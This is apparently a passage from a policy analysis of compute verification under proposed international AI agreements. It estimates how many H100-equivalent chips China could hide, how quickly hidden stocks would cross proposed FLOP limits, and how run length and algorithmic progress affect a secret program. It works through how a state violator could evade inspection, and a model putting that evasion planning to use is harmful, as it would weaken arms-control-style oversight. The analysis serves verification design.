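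Separate evidence from trade statistics makes a total in the hundreds of thousands of H100-equivalents believable. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. The largest alleged smuggling case involved about 141,000 H100-equivalents bought for $2.5 billion. At that price, the $3.2 billion gap would buy roughly 180,000, so this one route could account for more than a quarter of the median estimate.

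Chips smuggled into China have only had to evade American export controls, not the inspectors that hidden chips would face under an agreement China had joined. Reselling export-controlled chips is legal inside China, and dealers advertise them openly. Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs* describes projects that local authorities had approved in Xinjiang and Qinghai. About 80,500 of the chips were meant for a single state-owned data centre. The article doesn't establish that the owners had obtained the chips, but an officially approved facility of that size would be among the first places inspectors looked.

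Under an agreement, China could declare its smuggled chips, and it could hide chips it had bought legally or made itself. The number of hidden chips could therefore be lower or higher than the smuggling estimate. The estimate is relevant mainly because smuggled chips lack reliable records of their final owner, which would make them harder for inspectors to trace. Many are also scattered among companies that bought a few hundred at a time, and a secret program would have to acquire those before using them.

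If 660,000 H100-equivalents were about a third of China's total stock, China had around two million at the end of 2025. Hiding 10,000 would have required diverting 0.5% of that stock, hiding 100,000 would have required 5%, and hiding 500,000 would have required 25%.

### How many chips could a state divert?

For Plan A, the AI Futures Project estimates how much computing power a Chinese effort could divert without giving the United States unambiguous evidence, if it began a year before the agreement. The 80% confidence interval is 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI computing power. The median estimate is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, which does not account for later detection.

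In the project's scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, so the range runs from 200,000 to 2.8 million. The scenario's secret project has about 500,000, a third of the median. With the median stock, a program could perform 1.2 × 10^28 operations in eight months or 4.2 × 10^28 in 2.5 years.

A figure of 200 million by the end of 2028 is plausible if chip production keeps growing. Epoch AI's smuggling report implies a world total of about 22 million at the end of 2025, which would have to grow 2.1x a year to reach 200 million. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that the computing power sold each quarter has recently grown about 2.5x a year.

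The agreement's starting date therefore matters a great deal. At the end of 2025, the same 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's chips would have been only 22,000 to 310,000 H100-equivalents. Each year of delay roughly doubles what a state could hide, even if inspectors stay just as good at finding chips.

The number of hidden chips also depends on whose chips a percentage refers to. Astral Codex Ten reports that the plan would leave 1.5% of chips unlocated, but applies that figure to all existing chips in one place and to China's chips in another. According to Epoch AI, about 10% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in China. If that share is the same in 2029, 1.5% of the world's chips would be 3 million H100-equivalents, while 1.5% of China's would be 300,000.

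### Compared with frontier models

In July 2026, Epoch AI listed the training run for xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. In eight months, 100,000 hidden chips could perform 1.6 times as many operations, and 500,000 could perform eight times as many. In the same time, 10,000 chips would reach only a sixth of Grok 4's total, which is still almost four times the computation used to train GPT-4.

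Grok 4 came out in July 2025, so it is a poor guide to the frontier at the end of 2026. Epoch AI finds that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown roughly 5x a year since 2020. If that growth continued, the largest run of mid-2026 used about 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP, three times what 100,000 hidden chips could do in eight months. No published estimate confirms this. In September 2025, RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) still treated a run of 10^27 FLOP before June 2027 as an open question.

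The capacity of large data centres is better documented than the training runs inside them. According to Lee (2025, *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*), the largest site in December 2025 could complete more than 20 training runs the size of GPT-4 every month. GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, so the site could deliver over 4 × 10^26 FLOP a month. At that rate, it could match eight months of work by 100,000 hidden chips in about two months. Lee expects a Microsoft site in Wisconsin to manage more than 225 such runs a month by the end of 2027. That site would then do more training in one month than 500,000 hidden chips could do in eight.

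Long secret runs compare even less well with open ones if open developers keep adding computing capacity. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the record for capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that pace, it would grow almost 20-fold during a 2.5-year run. Whether a hidden stock of chips could produce the world's most capable model therefore depends heavily on what the agreement allows everyone else to do. Under Plan A, licensed developers would have hundreds of times as many chips as the secret program. If they instead had to stay below 10^24 FLOP, a secret program with only 10,000 chips could train on a far larger scale.

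### Compared with the limits in proposed agreements

Scher and colleagues propose a general limit of 10^24 FLOP, and a limit of 10^23 FLOP for further training of models that existed before the agreement. Other proposals set higher limits. According to a comparison by Koopmanschap and Barten, Al Ramiah and colleagues would prohibit runs above 10^25 FLOP, and Miotti and Aguirre would each prohibit runs above 10^27 FLOP. The table shows how long each stock of chips would take to reach these limits, at 40% utilisation and 9% attrition.

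| Limit (FLOP) | 16 chips | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips | 500,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 (further training only) | 6 months | 7 hours | 42 minutes | 8 minutes |
| 10^24 | 6.6 years | 3 days | 7 hours | 1.4 hours |
| 10^25 | Never | 29 days | 3 days | 14 hours |
| 10^27 | Never | 14 years | 10 months | 2 months |

A program with 10,000 or more hidden chips could break a limit of 10^24 within three days, so the longest worthwhile run doesn't affect whether it could break that limit. Run length matters for small stocks and for high limits such as 10^27.

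Sixteen H100s, the most that anyone could keep unregistered under Scher and colleagues' agreement, deliver about 2 × 10^23 FLOP in a year, a fifth of the general limit. At that rate, reaching the limit would take about five years. Scher and colleagues estimate two years because they assume the chips use a faster 8-bit format. Their rule counts each 8-bit operation as a full operation, so a violator couldn't stay within the limit by using the faster format.

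But 2 × 10^23 FLOP is twice the limit for further training of existing models. Sixteen chips would cross that lower limit in about six months, or in ten weeks on Scher and colleagues' assumptions. They count between 50 and 100 models trained above 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and they expect that many such models will have been released openly. A small group could start from one of these without doing any pre-training. The 16-chip rule therefore protects much less against modifying an existing model than against training a new one. Scher and colleagues accept that the rule may need tightening, for example to eight chips, which would double the time to about a year.

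Miotti's and Aguirre's proposals also limit computing speed. Dividing the limit on total FLOP by the limit on speed gives the time that the largest permitted facility would need, at full utilisation, to reach the total. Aguirre's speed limit of 10^20 FLOP/s corresponds to about 100,000 H100s. A facility of that size would reach 10^27 FLOP in 116 days at full utilisation, or in about ten months at 40% utilisation with failures. Miotti proposes the same total but a speed limit ten times lower, or about 10,000 H100s. A facility of that size would need more than three years even at full utilisation, far longer than any run that is worthwhile at recent rates of progress. Aguirre's limits are therefore looser, because a facility that kept to the speed limit could still exceed the limit on total FLOP in less than a year.

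### What older algorithms cost the program

By the time a long training run ends, its methods are out of date. If methods available elsewhere improve 3x a year, a developer using the best ones available when an eight-month run ends needs only 48% as many operations to get the same result. The 8.1 × 10^26 operations that 100,000 chips perform in eight months are then equivalent to 3.9 × 10^26 operations with up-to-date methods. For a 2.5-year run, the share is only 6%.

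The table gives the effective compute of both runs for 100,000 chips, measured in operations with the best recipe available when each run ends. It assumes that the program uses the best recipe available at the start and then keeps it.

| Algorithmic progress per year | Eight-month run | 2.5-year run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.1 × 10^26 | 2.8 × 10^27 |
| 1.5x | 6.2 × 10^26 | 1.0 × 10^27 |
| 2x | 5.1 × 10^26 | 4.9 × 10^26 |
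| 3x | 3.9 × 10^26 | 1.8 × 10^26 |

The two runs end with equal effective compute when algorithms improve just under 2x a year. At 3x, the longer run performs 3.5 times as many operations but ends with less than half the effective compute. The longer run is also less likely to finish undiscovered, so it is better on average only if algorithms improve by less than about 1.4x a year. An inspector who multiplied the hidden chips' annual output by 2.5 years without checking whether research had stopped could greatly overestimate the resulting model's effective compute.

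The program may also start with outdated training methods if it is cut off from other researchers. If training methods become 3x more efficient each year, each year of lag divides the program's effective compute by three. If it starts three years behind, training on 500,000 chips for eight months would be equivalent to only 7 × 10^25 operations with the latest methods.

Outdated training methods put the program behind other developers, but they don't keep it below a danger level fixed in advance. To judge that risk, the program's methods should be compared with those known when the limit was set, because later methods get more out of each hidden chip. Scher and colleagues point out that if algorithms improve 3x a year, the smallest chip cluster that needs monitoring shrinks by the same factor. Starting from 16 H100s, it would fall to a single H100 in about two and a half years. This is one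 of their main reasons for restricting research as well as chips.

### Which uncertainties matter most

The number of chips is by far the largest uncertainty. The ranges below are scenarios, not statistical intervals of equal confidence, but the uncertainties would rank in the same order even if the ranges changed considerably.

| Input | Range | Effect on total FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Number of hidden chips | 10,000 to 500,000 | 50x |
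| Run length | Eight months to 2.5 years | 3.5x |
| Sustained speed | 30% of the 16-bit peak to 50% of the 8-bit peak | 3.3x |
| Attrition over 2.5 years | 20% to 1% a year | 1.3x |

With speed and attrition held at their central values, the smallest and largest training totals for the three stocks differ by a factor of about 170. Knowing the exact run length would still leave inspectors with a 50-fold gap, while knowing the exact number of chips would shrink it to 3.5-fold. Even the AI Futures Project's narrower range for diverted chips spans a factor of 14, four times the effect of run length. Keeping good records of chips under an agreement would therefore reduce the uncertainty more than any better theory of how long a violator should train.

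Algorithms have the second-largest effect on effective compute, after the number of chips. If algorithms improve 3x a year, a fifty-fold difference in chips is equivalent to 3.6 years of algorithmic progress, while the difference between the two run lengths is equivalent to 1.1 years. A two-year lag in the secret program's algorithms would therefore outweigh the whole effect of run length on total FLOP.

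Chip count and run length also depend on each other. A stock of 500,000 chips is more likely to attract attention than one of 10,000, so its owner has more reason to finish quickly. This makes the largest total in the calculation, 1.4 × 10^28 FLOP, less likely than its 41% chance of escaping discovery suggests. A run on a small stock is more likely to last the full 2.5 years. Treating the two inputs as independent therefore exaggerates the likely spread of totals, although the number of chips remains the main source of uncertainty.
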